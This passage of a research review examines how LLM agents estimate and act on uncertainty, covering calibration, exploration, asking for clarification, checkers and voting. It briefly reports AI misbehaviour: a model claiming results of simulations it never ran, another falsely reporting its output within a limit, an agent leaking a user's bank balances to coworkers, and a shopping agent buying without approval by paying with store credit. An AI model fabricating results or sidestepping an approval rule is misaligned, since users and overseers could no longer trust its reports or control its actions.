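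The list includes SWE-bench, a programming benchmark often used for agents, which checks whether a proposed change to a program passes a set of tests. Any agent benchmark that counts only completed tasks gives a zero both to an agent that hands a difficult case to staff and to one that refunds the wrong ticket.

### A penalty that makes honesty pay

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. Let the penalty be c points. An answer with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

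p − c(1 − p).

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, we set c/(1 + c) = t and solve for c, which gives

c = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, apparently by mistake, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

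| Chance of being right | Expected score, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.40 | −1.40 |

Others had already proposed penalties, but Kalai and colleagues add that the threshold should be explicit and that the main benchmarks should adopt it, because one more specialised test of hallucination would hardly affect the rankings that developers care about. Stating the penalty lets the same model adapt to different penalties. Otherwise, a cautious model will do better under some and a bold one under others. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

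### Objections to the scoring rule

The rule helps only if a model estimates p well. A model that estimates its chance of being right at 80%, but is right only half the time, will answer under the 75% rule and lose a point per question on average. Training on such scores could improve its estimates, but Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose changing the tests. They argue that developers would respond to the change, but they don't show this by experiment. Damani and colleagues changed the reward itself and calibration improved, which makes the argument more plausible.

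Models may also ignore the stated threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to decline a question when their confidence was below a given threshold. Given the same instructions as GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 27B declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and only 34.4% above that. The researchers then tried 20 other wordings, and with 13 of them Gemma declined more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. A test with a stated penalty may therefore partly measure how well a model responds to its particular wording.

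Some confident mistakes come from lacking a skill rather than a fact. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in a chain of thought, reliably finds the single D. Penalizing wrong answers might make DeepSeek-V3 decline the question, but it wouldn't improve the model's ability to count letters.

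A general test also can't account for how serious a mistake would be in a particular job. Kalai and colleagues concede this, and suggest that fairly arbitrary thresholds are good enough if they are explicit. A company can choose a threshold that suits its own work. If each correct refund decision saves an airline $5 in staff time and each wrong one costs $45, the agent should decide alone only when 5p is greater than 45(1 − p), where p is the probability that its decision is correct. This means it should be more than 90% confident.

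### Uncertainty that an agent can remove

An agent can ask the customer a question or look in the database, whereas someone taking an exam can only answer or leave the question blank. Oh and colleagues argue that this difference changes what researchers need to measure. An agent's confidence in its final answer is a poor indicator of whether it asked the right questions along the way.

They propose adding up uncertainty over the whole trajectory:

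total = U(request) + Σ [U(action) + U(observation)],

where U can be entropy, and the observation is the reply from the customer or tool. Take the customer with two reservations who writes "cancel my flight". A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of one bit. If one agent picks a reservation at random, its action contributes one bit. If another asks which flight she means, its question contributes almost nothing, her reply contributes one bit, and the cancellation that follows contributes nothing. After the request, both trajectories have the same total, although one agent has a 50% chance of cancelling the wrong flight and the other has resolved the doubt. A useful measure would have to treat uncertainty that the agent removed differently from uncertainty that it ignored.

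Oh et al. tested simpler measures on τ²-bench. They averaged the uncertainty of the agent's own actions and checked how well the average separated successes from failures. The last three columns give AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Agent and tasks | Success rate | Token probabilities | Entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
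| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Only GPT-4.1's telecom results showed a statistically significant link between confidence and success. Kimi-K2.5 failed so few telecom tasks that its scores there are imprecise. On retail tasks, where it failed more than half the time, none of the signals predicted failure much better than chance.

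An agent's probabilities are also a poor guide to what other people will say. Oh and colleagues found that the agent's model assigned markedly different probabilities to the customer's messages than the model playing the customer did.

A confident mistake can raise an agent's confidence in its next step by producing a misleading result, according to *When Does an Agent Know It Is Lost?*, a doctoral research proposal (Mao, 2026). If the airline's agent looks up the wrong reservation, for example, it will receive a complete and valid record, with nothing to show that the record belongs to another trip.

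### Confidence halfway through a search

A warning is most useful before the agent has finished. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether early warnings are possible on long research tasks. Five openly available models, with 27 billion to one trillion parameters, attempted each question from three test sets eight times. The agents could search the web and read pages, using up to 80 tool calls. They stated their confidence at every step.

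Confidence stated at the end of the task separated successes from failures well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. On the two web-browsing sets, it also did better than measuring agreement among the eight attempts, which takes far more compute. On the third set, of expert-level exam questions, one measure of agreement did slightly better.

Halfway through an attempt, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through. Combining several signals didn't help. At the halfway point, the agents' average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. A monitor that flagged every attempt with confidence below 90% at that point would catch 96% of the failures, but it would flag nearly every attempt. About 64% of its warnings would be right, compared with an overall failure rate of 62%. The same rule applied at the end would catch 76% of failures,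 and 88% of its warnings would be right.

Li and colleagues think an agent's early confidence is a poor predictor of success because agents often abandon one line of search for another. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% during searches it later abandoned, then rose to 85% when it found the right answer, Francis L. Bartels. On BrowseComp, the English browsing test, 87% of attempts included at least one such change, with an average of 8.5 per attempt.

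Confidence had almost no relation to success before an agent's last change of direction and a moderate relation afterwards, as this explanation predicts. But the last change usually comes late, when the agent also has more information, so this pattern alone can't show that changing direction is the cause.

Programming tasks give some further support. In these tasks, an agent's early actions change files and limit what it can do later, and agents changed direction less often. On a set of command-line tasks, the stated confidence of three models had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point. An airline agent's work has features of both kinds of task, because the agent can repeat a lookup but can't undo a cancellation.

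### Signs of an agent going round in circles

The pattern of steps might reveal more than a single step does. In *From Sequence to Structure*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) scored the steps of failed attempts for risk and examined the riskiest step in each attempt. These steps occurred throughout the attempts, not just near the end. On average, they scored 0.981 for repetition and 0.883 for stagnation, which suggests that the agents were repeating themselves without making progress.

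Those averages come from failed attempts only, so they don't show that repetition separates failures from successes. A successful agent will repeat itself too if it has to check six reservations for a travel organiser. The risk score may also have favoured repetitive steps in the first place.

Better evidence comes from a method that Ma and colleagues built on this idea. The method links each step to the earlier steps it repeats, extends or responds to, and passes uncertainty along these links. They tested it with six models on τ²-bench, GAIA and a set of command-line tasks. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.577 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.861 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. It had the highest average of the six methods tested for every model, but led the runner-up by only 0.01 to 0.05. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of method. The links still helped, since replacing them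 with random ones reduced the AUROC for one model from 0.718 to 0.681.

Repetition might also explain a strange result in the same paper. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.205 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. This is much worse than random (0.5), although Ma and colleagues call it close to random. It means that attempts with more probable text tended to fail more often. An agent that keeps making the same call assigns high probability to its own text, which would produce this pattern. Reversing the signal would raise the AUROC to 0.795, but we shouldn't rely on that, because the paper's main comparison gives 0.547 for the same model and signal on τ²-bench.

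### Stated confidence against a step counter

Failing agents often keep going until they run out of steps, so a high step count is a warning sign. Lin and colleagues therefore compared agents' stated chances of success with predictions from a simple formula that used only the step number.

The first test gave Qwen2.5-32B 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one article. The agent had up to six steps and succeeded on 65.7% of questions. Its stated chance of success was 17 points too low on average at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. These errors partly cancel out when averaged over all steps, so a single calibration score makes the agent look better calibrated than it is late in a task. The agent's forecasts separated successes from failures slightly better than the step number did, with an AUROC of 0.591 against 0.562, but the difference may be due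 to chance.

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly than Qwen (71.7%) but was worse calibrated. Its average calibration error was 0.248, about twice Qwen's 0.125, and it was overconfident at every step. Its forecasts still ranked attempts by how likely they were to succeed better than the step number did, so they could be useful if adjusted downwards.

On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks with a limit of 50 steps, the step number predicted the outcome better than the agent's own forecast did. For Qwen3.5-9B, the step number had an AUROC of 0.755 and the forecast had 0.533. Over the last ten steps, the forecast was 42 points too high for Qwen3.5-9B and 83 points too high for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's forecast had an AUROC of 0.293, so the agent tended to be more confident when it was going to fail. These are small models, and Gemini's attempts averaged only 2.7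 steps, so the study can't show how well a leading model would judge its chances in a long task.

Multiplying the confidence of each step doesn't give the confidence of the whole task, even if every step is perfectly calibrated. Suppose two steps both depend on whether the agent has read a fare class correctly, which it does half the time. The right confidence for each step is 50%, and the product is 25%. But both steps succeed 50% of the time, because they succeed or fail together. Lin and colleagues found a smaller gap on ALFWorld. After 20 steps, the product of Qwen3.5-9B's actual success rates per step was 49%, while 62% of its attempts had no wrong steps.

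Stated confidence usually introduces a larger error in the other direction, making the estimate too high because overconfidence compounds across steps. If an agent claims 90% confidence in each of four steps but is right on only 80%, multiplying its confidences gives a 66% chance of success, when the actual chance is 41% if the steps are independent. When Lin and colleagues chained four questions together, multiplying the confidences raised calibration error from 0.16–0.20 per step to 0.36–0.53 for the chain, mostly because of this compounding.

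### Does confidence fall when the task is out-of-distribution?

Next-token training gives no reason to expect that an agent can tell when it is likely to fail. The penalty −ln q trains a model's probabilities to match how often things happen in the training text, but doesn't directly constrain them anywhere else. If the airline cuts its cancellation window from 24 hours to six, the model may still give the old answer the same probability, although that answer is now often wrong. Token probabilities can also fall for reasons irrelevant to the task, such as a tool's odd name. Damani and colleagues found that training with right-or-wrong rewards often harms calibration on other kinds of problem, which is another reason to doubt that agents can predict their own failures.

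A direct test would give an agent familiar and altered versions of the same task and check whether its confidence fell as much as its success rate. None of the experiments above does this. Li and colleagues' agents were badly overconfident on questions about obscure facts, but those questions were hard as well as unusual, so their difficulty may explain some of the overconfidence.

Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld experiment comes closest to testing this in unfamiliar situations. It used the simulation's "unseen" tasks, and a planning program identified each step that took the agent further from its goal. At the first such step, Qwen3.5-9B's average stated confidence in its action was 86% and Llama-3.1-8B's was 84%. A warning at that point would have been valuable, because only 10% of Qwen's attempts with a wrong step succeeded, and 8% of Llama's. But "unseen" is the benchmark's own label, and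 the tasks may not have been out-of-distribution for these two models, whose training data may have included similar ones.

Llama's 84% confidence at its first wrong step was about the same as its confidence at other steps. About 96% of its steps were correct, and its stated confidence was 11 points below its actual success rate in the first ten steps and 13 points below in the last ten. That implies a usual confidence of roughly 83% to 85%.

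## Do agents explore, ask and change course when they are unsure?

An agent that estimates its uncertainty well still has to act on that estimate. Suppose a customer with two reservations writes "cancel my flight", and two agents correctly judge that there is an 80% chance she means the earlier one. One agent cancels the earlier reservation, and the other asks her which flight she means. Both are equally well calibrated, but the first will cancel the wrong flight in about one in five such cases.

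### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a wrong refund costs the airline $200, and a question costs $5 in time and the customer's patience. If the agent's preferred action has a probability p of being right, acting immediately costs 200(1 − p) on average. Asking costs $5, provided the answer settles the matter. Asking is therefore cheaper when

200(1 − p) > 5,

which means p < 0.975. The agent should ask whenever it is less than 97.5% sure. In general, if a question costs c and a mistake costs L, it should ask when p is below 1 − c/L.

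Suppose a wrong action costs $200 and asking a question costs $5. An agent that acts when it is 80% sure loses $40 on average, so it would do better to ask. Asking every time also wastes money, because at 99% confidence acting loses only $2 on average.

If the customer's reply removes the doubt only half the time, and the agent otherwise follows its first guess, asking prevents only half of the expected loss. The threshold then falls to 95%.

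The rule also fails if the estimate is wrong. An agent that is right 85% of the time but estimates its chances at 99% will follow the rule, skip the question and lose $30 on average. Its behavior looks the same as that of an agent that correctly estimates 85% and still doesn't ask.

Exploring is more useful when an agent has many similar decisions still to make, because what it learns can help with later requests, while asking a question usually helps with only one. For example, if the airline's cancellation tool starts returning "pending", one extra lookup for the first customer could prevent mistakes with the next hundred.

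### Five buttons and a hundred presses

Researchers study exploration with a problem called a multi-armed bandit. In the main version in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024), a model can press five buttons a total of 100 times. One button gives a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. Nobody tells the model which button is best, and it sees only the result of the button it presses.

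An obvious method is to try each button once and then always press the one with the highest average reward so far. This "greedy" method often fails because the best button has a 40% chance of giving no reward on its first press, and there is an 87% chance that at least one of the others gives a reward. When both happen, the best button's average is zero and another button's average always stays above zero, so the player never returns to the best one. This alone makes the method fail in about 35% of games.

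Better methods give rarely tried buttons an advantage. The upper confidence bound (UCB) method adds a bonus to each button's average. In a common version, the bonus after t presses is √(2 ln t / n) for a button pressed n times. After 50 presses, a button with an average of 0.5 from 30 presses scores 1.01, while a button with an average of 0.4 from three presses scores 2.01. UCB presses the second button because so little is known about it.

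Krishnamurthy and colleagues used many different prompts to test whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 could find the best of several buttons by pressing them repeatedly. With the plainest prompt and 500 presses per run, GPT-4 gave up on the best button early in more than 60% of 20 runs. With some other prompts, it made the opposite mistake and kept pressing all the buttons about equally often.

The only combination of model and prompt that succeeded was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of each button's presses and average payout that the researchers' software had calculated. In a retest with 200 presses, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of the game in 3% of 40 runs, compared with 2% for UCB. The rate rose to 12% when GPT-4 received the raw list of results instead of the summary.

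Failing to explore doesn't always hurt an agent in a short game. Over 100 presses, GPT-4's median winnings with the plainest prompt were higher than those of a standard method that explores well. Five of its ten runs never pressed the best button in the last 50 presses, but others had found it quickly and stayed with it. Runs that get stuck on a worse button keep winning less than they could, however, so the loss grows with the length of the game.

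### Stating the right rule and breaking it

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied why three of Google's Gemma 2 models explore poorly. With ten buttons and 50 presses, the smallest model (2 billion parameters) tried four buttons on average, and the two larger ones tried 6.5. Without a chain of thought, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons.

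The small and large models failed in different ways. When the history contained many presses of one button, the 2-billion-parameter model chose that button 96% of the time, even if it gave low rewards. Models similarly continue a record full of wrong totals with more wrong totals. The 27-billion-parameter model copied the most frequent choice only 14% of the time, but it preferred the best button it had already tried and left others untested.

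The researchers then told the largest model to write out the UCB method, calculate the scores and act on them. The model identified the right button in its written reasoning 87% of the time. Even when it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. It usually pressed the best button it had already tried (58% of the time, or 64% according to the paper's introduction). The researchers call this failure to act on correct reasoning the "knowing-doing gap".

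Training the models by reward helped them explore. The researchers let them play, rewarded their winnings and reinforced the chains of thought that led to higher rewards. After 30,000 updates, the share of buttons the smallest model tried had risen by 12 percentage points. When its history contained only a few repeated presses, it chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%. When the history contained a long run of repeats, it still copied them too often. An extra reward for trying a new button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%.

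These results are weaker evidence about the knowing-doing gap itself, because the researchers measured the gap in the largest model but ran their main training experiments on the two smaller ones. The simplest and most effective change was to make the largest model try every button once at the start, after which it did almost as well as UCB. The model could use the information once it had it, but didn't gather it on its own.

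### Learning what a customer prefers

After exploring, an agent has to revise its beliefs by the right amount given the evidence it found. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated flight-booking assistant. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the customer wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, a customer has one of five attitudes, from a strong preference for low values to a strong preference for high ones. This gives 624 possible sets of preferences, excluding the customer who cares about none of the features.

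Suppose a customer is equally likely to care only about price, only about duration or only about stops. She chooses a flight that is the cheapest and has the fewest stops, but isn't the shortest. Bayes' rule then gives duration a probability of zero, and price and stops 50% each. An assistant that concludes "she wants cheap flights" has gone beyond the evidence. That conclusion would be justified if she next chose the cheapest flight over one with fewer stops.

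A program that applies Bayes' rule exactly improved its accuracy on new sets of flights from 58% after one round to 81% after five. The eight untrained language models finished between 37% and 58%, where guessing would give 33%, and most hardly improved after the first round. Asking for a chain of thought or allowing 30 rounds didn't help much. People also fell well short of the program, improving from 39% to 47%.

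The untrained models did much better when the customers were real people, though they still didn't learn from the customers' choices. Qiu and colleagues think they did better because most people have predictable preferences. Models fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option, according to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*. An assistant that assumes this would please many customers but keep disappointing one who will pay more to avoid a stop.

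### Imitating a reasoner that makes mistakes

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models to imitate the Bayesian program, including its mistakes. For comparison, they trained the same models on the customers' actual choices. Final accuracies were 68% to 76% after training on the program and 53% to 62% after training on the actual choices.

The program is sometimes wrong, but it works better as a teacher than one that is always right, because its recommendation always follows from the evidence so far. A model can therefore learn how to get from the evidence to the recommendation. A teacher that is always right picks the correct flight even in the first round, when the assistant knows nothing about the customer and nothing in the conversation explains why that flight is correct.

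The training used only flights, but much of the improvement carried over to other tasks:

| Model | Flights, before and after | Hotels, before and after | Web shopping, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 76% | 37% → 66% | 54% → 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% → 75% | 41% → 65% | 59% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% → 68% | 36% → 59% | 43% → 69% |

The shopping results are more impressive than the hotel results, because the hotel task has almost the same structure as the flight task. The shopping task uses real product descriptions and preferences such as "machine washable". Still, all three tasks require a model to infer fixed preferences from repeated choices, which is only one kind of reasoning under uncertainty.

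In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that the trained Gemma model agreed with the Bayesian program's best choice 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. They could also read estimates of the customer's preferences from the model's middle layers, and changing those estimates partly changed its recommendations. This suggests that the model does more than imitate the program's outputs.

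The version trained on correct answers also held information about the customer's preferences, but it used less of it when choosing a flight. Schmied and colleagues found a similar gap between a model's written calculation and its action.

### Newer models can do the calculation

All of these models are old or small, and none had the long training in reasoning that leading models now receive. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested what such reasoning adds. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein, each with a made-up name and randomly chosen properties. The model could order six kinds of laboratory test to identify a sample's class. After each result, it had to state a probability for every class.

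With reasoning switched off, even recent models gave the true class, on average, at least 30 percentage points less probability after six tests than an ideal reasoner that chose its own tests. With reasoning switched on, Google's Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner throughout. The remaining errors in the models' working were mostly arithmetic slips.

In a harder version, no formula gives the exact answer, so the usual approach is to run a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it couldn't run programs, it sometimes reported the results of simulations it had never run. When the researchers let it run Python, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the ideal reasoner.

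These worlds were new to the models, so memorised answers can't explain their success, but the method they needed, Bayes' rule, is in many textbooks. The researchers also supplied every probability the models needed. An airline's agent isn't given the probability that a customer who writes "cancel my flight" means the earlier one, so it has to estimate that before it can apply the rule.

In one experiment, models played a game in which they guessed an animal from yes-or-no answers, relying on their own estimates. Reasoning made their beliefs much more consistent, but even Gemma 4 31B stayed consistent only for up to about ten questions.

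A model's probability estimates can also change from one conversation to the next. Suppose it gives one outcome a 60% chance and the only alternative 50%. A bookmaker could sell it a bet on each outcome, with a $1 payout for the winning bet, for a total of $1.10, and the model would lose 10 cents whichever outcome occurred. When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in separate conversations, such contradictions appeared in more than half of the cases for nearly every model and rule they tested. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. An agent that starts a new session for each request would therefore do better with a written record of its earlier estimates.

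### When a reliable tool stops working

Customers' preferences and protein classes stayed fixed in these tests, but an agent's surroundings can change while it works. Psychologists test how people handle such changes with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. People sort cards by a rule, such as colour, which they work out from being told "right" or "wrong". The rule then changes without warning, and the psychologist records how long they keep using the old one.

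*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted this idea for agents that arrange meetings. The agent has three groups of tools that do the same job, but only one group works at any time. The group that works changes after turns 15, 40 and 65 of a 90-turn session. The tools' names and descriptions stay the same, and a call to the wrong group returns only a failure.

After turn 40, the session splits into three versions. In one, the group that worked at the beginning works again. In another, nothing changes. In the third, the working group is one that has never worked before. Ye counted a turn as complete if the agent used the working group and any supporting tools it needed, and avoided forbidden actions. Each model had 16 runs:

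| Model | Earlier group works again | No change | New group works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 94% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 99% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74% | 80% | 39% |

Every model did worst when a group that had never worked before started working and the model had to rely on it. Gemini didn't call that group in 57% of those turns. DeepSeek tended to pick one group early in a session and keep using it, so its results depended heavily on whether that group was working.

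Ye also reports a stricter score, which multiplies together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. An agent that sends half its calls to the working group after each of two changes scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. GPT-5.5 completed the most turns after a switch to a new group, but its average score was only 0.14, one of the lowest, because it usually called one or two other groups along with the working one.

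Whether that is a weakness depends on what the tools do. Checking three calendars does little harm, and the test didn't deduct points for it. But an agent that sends the same refund through three payment systems might pay the customer three times.

### Requests that should prompt a question

An unclear request may look normal, whereas a failed call shows that something is wrong. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions they should have declined or queried, such as those with missing facts or false premises. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason at length lowered their ability to abstain by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, plausibly because such training mostly uses problems that have an answer and gives models little practice in recognising those that don't. This training usually rewards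 models for always answering, as do tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

Programming agents have a similar difficulty. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues gave agents incomplete bug reports and a simulated user who knew the missing details. The agents got useful information and solved more tasks when they talked to the user, but they had trouble telling incomplete reports from complete ones, so their main weakness was noticing that they needed to ask. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may score differently.

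A case from late 2026 shows the harm an agent can do when it doesn't ask for clarification. Katherine Bindley of the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint, reports that Shane Mac, the head of a start-up, gave a personal agent called Grok Bot access to his bank accounts. The agent confused chat groups with similar names and posted a picture of his account balances and household expenses to his company's Slack, where his employees could see it. Mac wrote that it had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly", and said the developers had told him they had fixed the problem.

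If asking takes ten cents' worth of Mac's time and he would pay $1,000 to avoid the leak, the agent should ask unless it is more than 99.99% sure it has the right group. Mac had given the agent read-only access to his bank accounts, so it couldn't move his money, but this didn't stop it from sharing what it had read.

The same article describes an agent from Meta that organised a birthday party and merged two invited children with the same first name into one guest. We can't tell from these anecdotes how often agents make such mistakes, and Mac had used his agent since August without a problem.

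### How much do better instructions help?

Many of these agents may simply have lacked good instructions. In Ye's test, a short prompt told the agents to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's strict score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, so both models could evidently follow a sensible rule that they hadn't adopted by themselves. The prompt hardly helped the two weaker models. MiMo's score rose from 0.13 to 0.15 and Gemini's from 0.25 to 0.32.

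The tool descriptions also affected how many tools the models called. GPT-5.5 called all five storage services on every turn when Ye described them as parts of one system, but only about one when Ye described them as competitors that could each do the whole job. Gemini also called fewer services after this change, but it mostly settled on one that didn't work.

Another option is to leave the final decision to ordinary software. Qiu and colleagues asked models to state what they believed about a customer's preferences, then had a program choose the flight that best matched those beliefs. This generally worked better than asking the models to recommend a flight. The method only suits tasks simple enough for preferences to be written as a formula, and their shopping task was too complex for that.

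Strong models may need less of this help. Earlier systems for asking informative questions hard-coded much of the probability calculation in the harness, because their designers didn't trust language models to do it. Filbry and colleagues found that modern reasoning models performed about as well when they updated the probabilities themselves. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models came fairly close to Bayesian updating, but every model departed from it in some ways, even when researchers told it to follow it.

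A rule in the harness also covers only the situations its author expected. Bindley describes a shopping agent that needed its user's approval before charging a credit card. It bought her a bikini without approval because it paid with store credit. Ye's prompt has a similar limit. It tells an agent to switch after a failure, and every broken tool in the test reported its failure. If the airline's cancellation tool returned "pending" for a refund that never arrived, the instruction to switch would not apply.

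## Can tools, checks and further training make up for the weakness?

The airline's cancellation tool doesn't check the fare rules, so if an agent wrongly approves a cancellation, the refund still goes through. The airline could fix part of this with a few lines of code that make the tool refuse to cancel tickets booked more than 24 hours ago unless an exception applies. The language model would be no more reliable, but one kind of mistake could no longer reach a customer.

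Developers can also have the model answer several times and use the most common answer, let it think for longer, or train it on its own attempts. If these methods fail, a person can take over.

### A model that proposes and a program that checks

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) developed the first idea into a general design. The model proposes a complete plan, and a set of checkers examines it before anyone carries it out. Hard checkers test whether the plan is correct, for example whether each action is possible at that point in the plan. Soft checkers judge matters such as style, and may be language models. A controller collects the checkers' feedback and sends it to the model, which proposes a new plan. The feedback can be a bare "try again", a list of every error, or a suggested repair.

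A checker is sound if it never accepts an incorrect plan. With sound hard checkers, the system never returns a plan that breaks the rules, but it may still fail to find a plan because it depends on the model to propose a correct one.

GPT-4's success rate on ordinary Blocksworld problems rose from 34.3% to 82% within 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, a plan-checking program. With VAL's feedback, the rate reached 70% on a set of delivery problems but only about 10% on the disguised problems of Mystery Blocksworld.

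If 15 attempts without feedback each had an independent 34.3% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.8% of the time. With GPT-4's 4.3% on the disguised problems, the figure would be 48%. Both actual results are lower, so the model must have kept failing on the same problems, even with feedback. The shortfall is much larger on the disguised problems, so the checker helped least when the wording was least familiar. Kambhampati and colleagues say that models have difficulty generating plausible plans at all for these problems.

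A checker helps more when the model proposes better plans. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) reports that ten rounds of checking raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 2.78% to 15% on a travel-planning test with budgets and other constraints. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), o1-preview with a checker solved 98.2% of Blocksworld problems that needed plans of 20 or more steps, in at most seven rounds.

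Kambhampati and colleagues claimed that language models can't plan by themselves. This has not held up well, since GPT-5 later solved about as many problems as a conventional planner, but their design doesn't depend on the claim. They accept that a conventional planner can use far less computation on problems it can handle, but their design is meant for requests that nobody has translated into a planner's formal language, such as a holiday described in ordinary English.

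The guarantee covers only the rules in the checker. If the airline cuts its cancellation window from 24 hours to six and nobody updates the program, it will keep approving refunds the airline no longer allows. The program also can't determine which of two reservations a customer meant. Someone has to write the rules. Language models can help, but Kambhampati and colleagues want a human expert to approve the result.

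### When the model checks itself

A simpler option is to ask the model to review its own answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models had trouble correcting their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying.

Kambhampati and colleagues asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. It was no better at checking a colouring than at finding one. When it criticised its own answers, it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and finished with a wrong one.

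False alarms matter most when the first answers are usually right. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right. If its review makes a fifth of the right answers wrong and corrects a fifth of the wrong ones, it loses 14 right answers and gains six, which leaves 62.

*AhaPro* (November 2026) still describes unaided self-correction as unreliable in its review of earlier research. It mentions that telling the model where its error is can improve self-correction, as can using rewards to train the model to correct itself over several turns. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that small models became less accurate as their self-correction grew beyond a certain length.

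Leading models now check their work often, but their checks can miss important failures. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight recent models at different reasoning-effort settings. On a set of programming tasks, all eight checked their work more at higher effort, both on tasks they passed and on tasks they failed. In a separate task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its output was within a numerical limit, but the output failed the test's own check of that limit. The same model had passed the task at low effort.

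Checks that bring in new information look more promising. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that agents were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark, when they explicitly verified their results, for example by writing tests or comparing search results. A failed test can show a mistake that rereading would miss. The finding is only a correlation, however, and success may also lead to checking, since an agent that is already close to an answer has more to test.

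### A million steps without a mistake

Voting needs no checker. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The paper used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write a long chain of thought.

The researchers had the model make one move per call. Each time, they gave it the general strategy, the current arrangement of the discs and the previous move, and it returned the next move and the resulting arrangement. Because each call started afresh, the model never saw a long record that might contain its own mistakes. The software requested each move repeatedly until one answer had come up three more times than any other.

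To see why this works, suppose that each vote is right with probability p, that all wrong votes agree with one another, and that an answer needs a lead of k votes to win. A vote that the right answer wins contains some number w of wrong votes and w + k right ones. Any particular sequence of this kind has probability pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. If we swap right and wrong throughout, we get a sequence that the wrong answer wins, with probability pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The first is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever w is. The same ratio therefore holds for all sequences together, and the chance that the wrong answer wins is

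1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ).

With p at 99%, every extra vote in the required lead multiplies the odds of a correct step by 99:

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong step | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 votes | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

GPT-4.1 mini was better than this, with an error rate of roughly one in 1,000 per vote. At that rate, a three-vote lead gives a 99.9% chance of finishing without an error, and the run finished without one.

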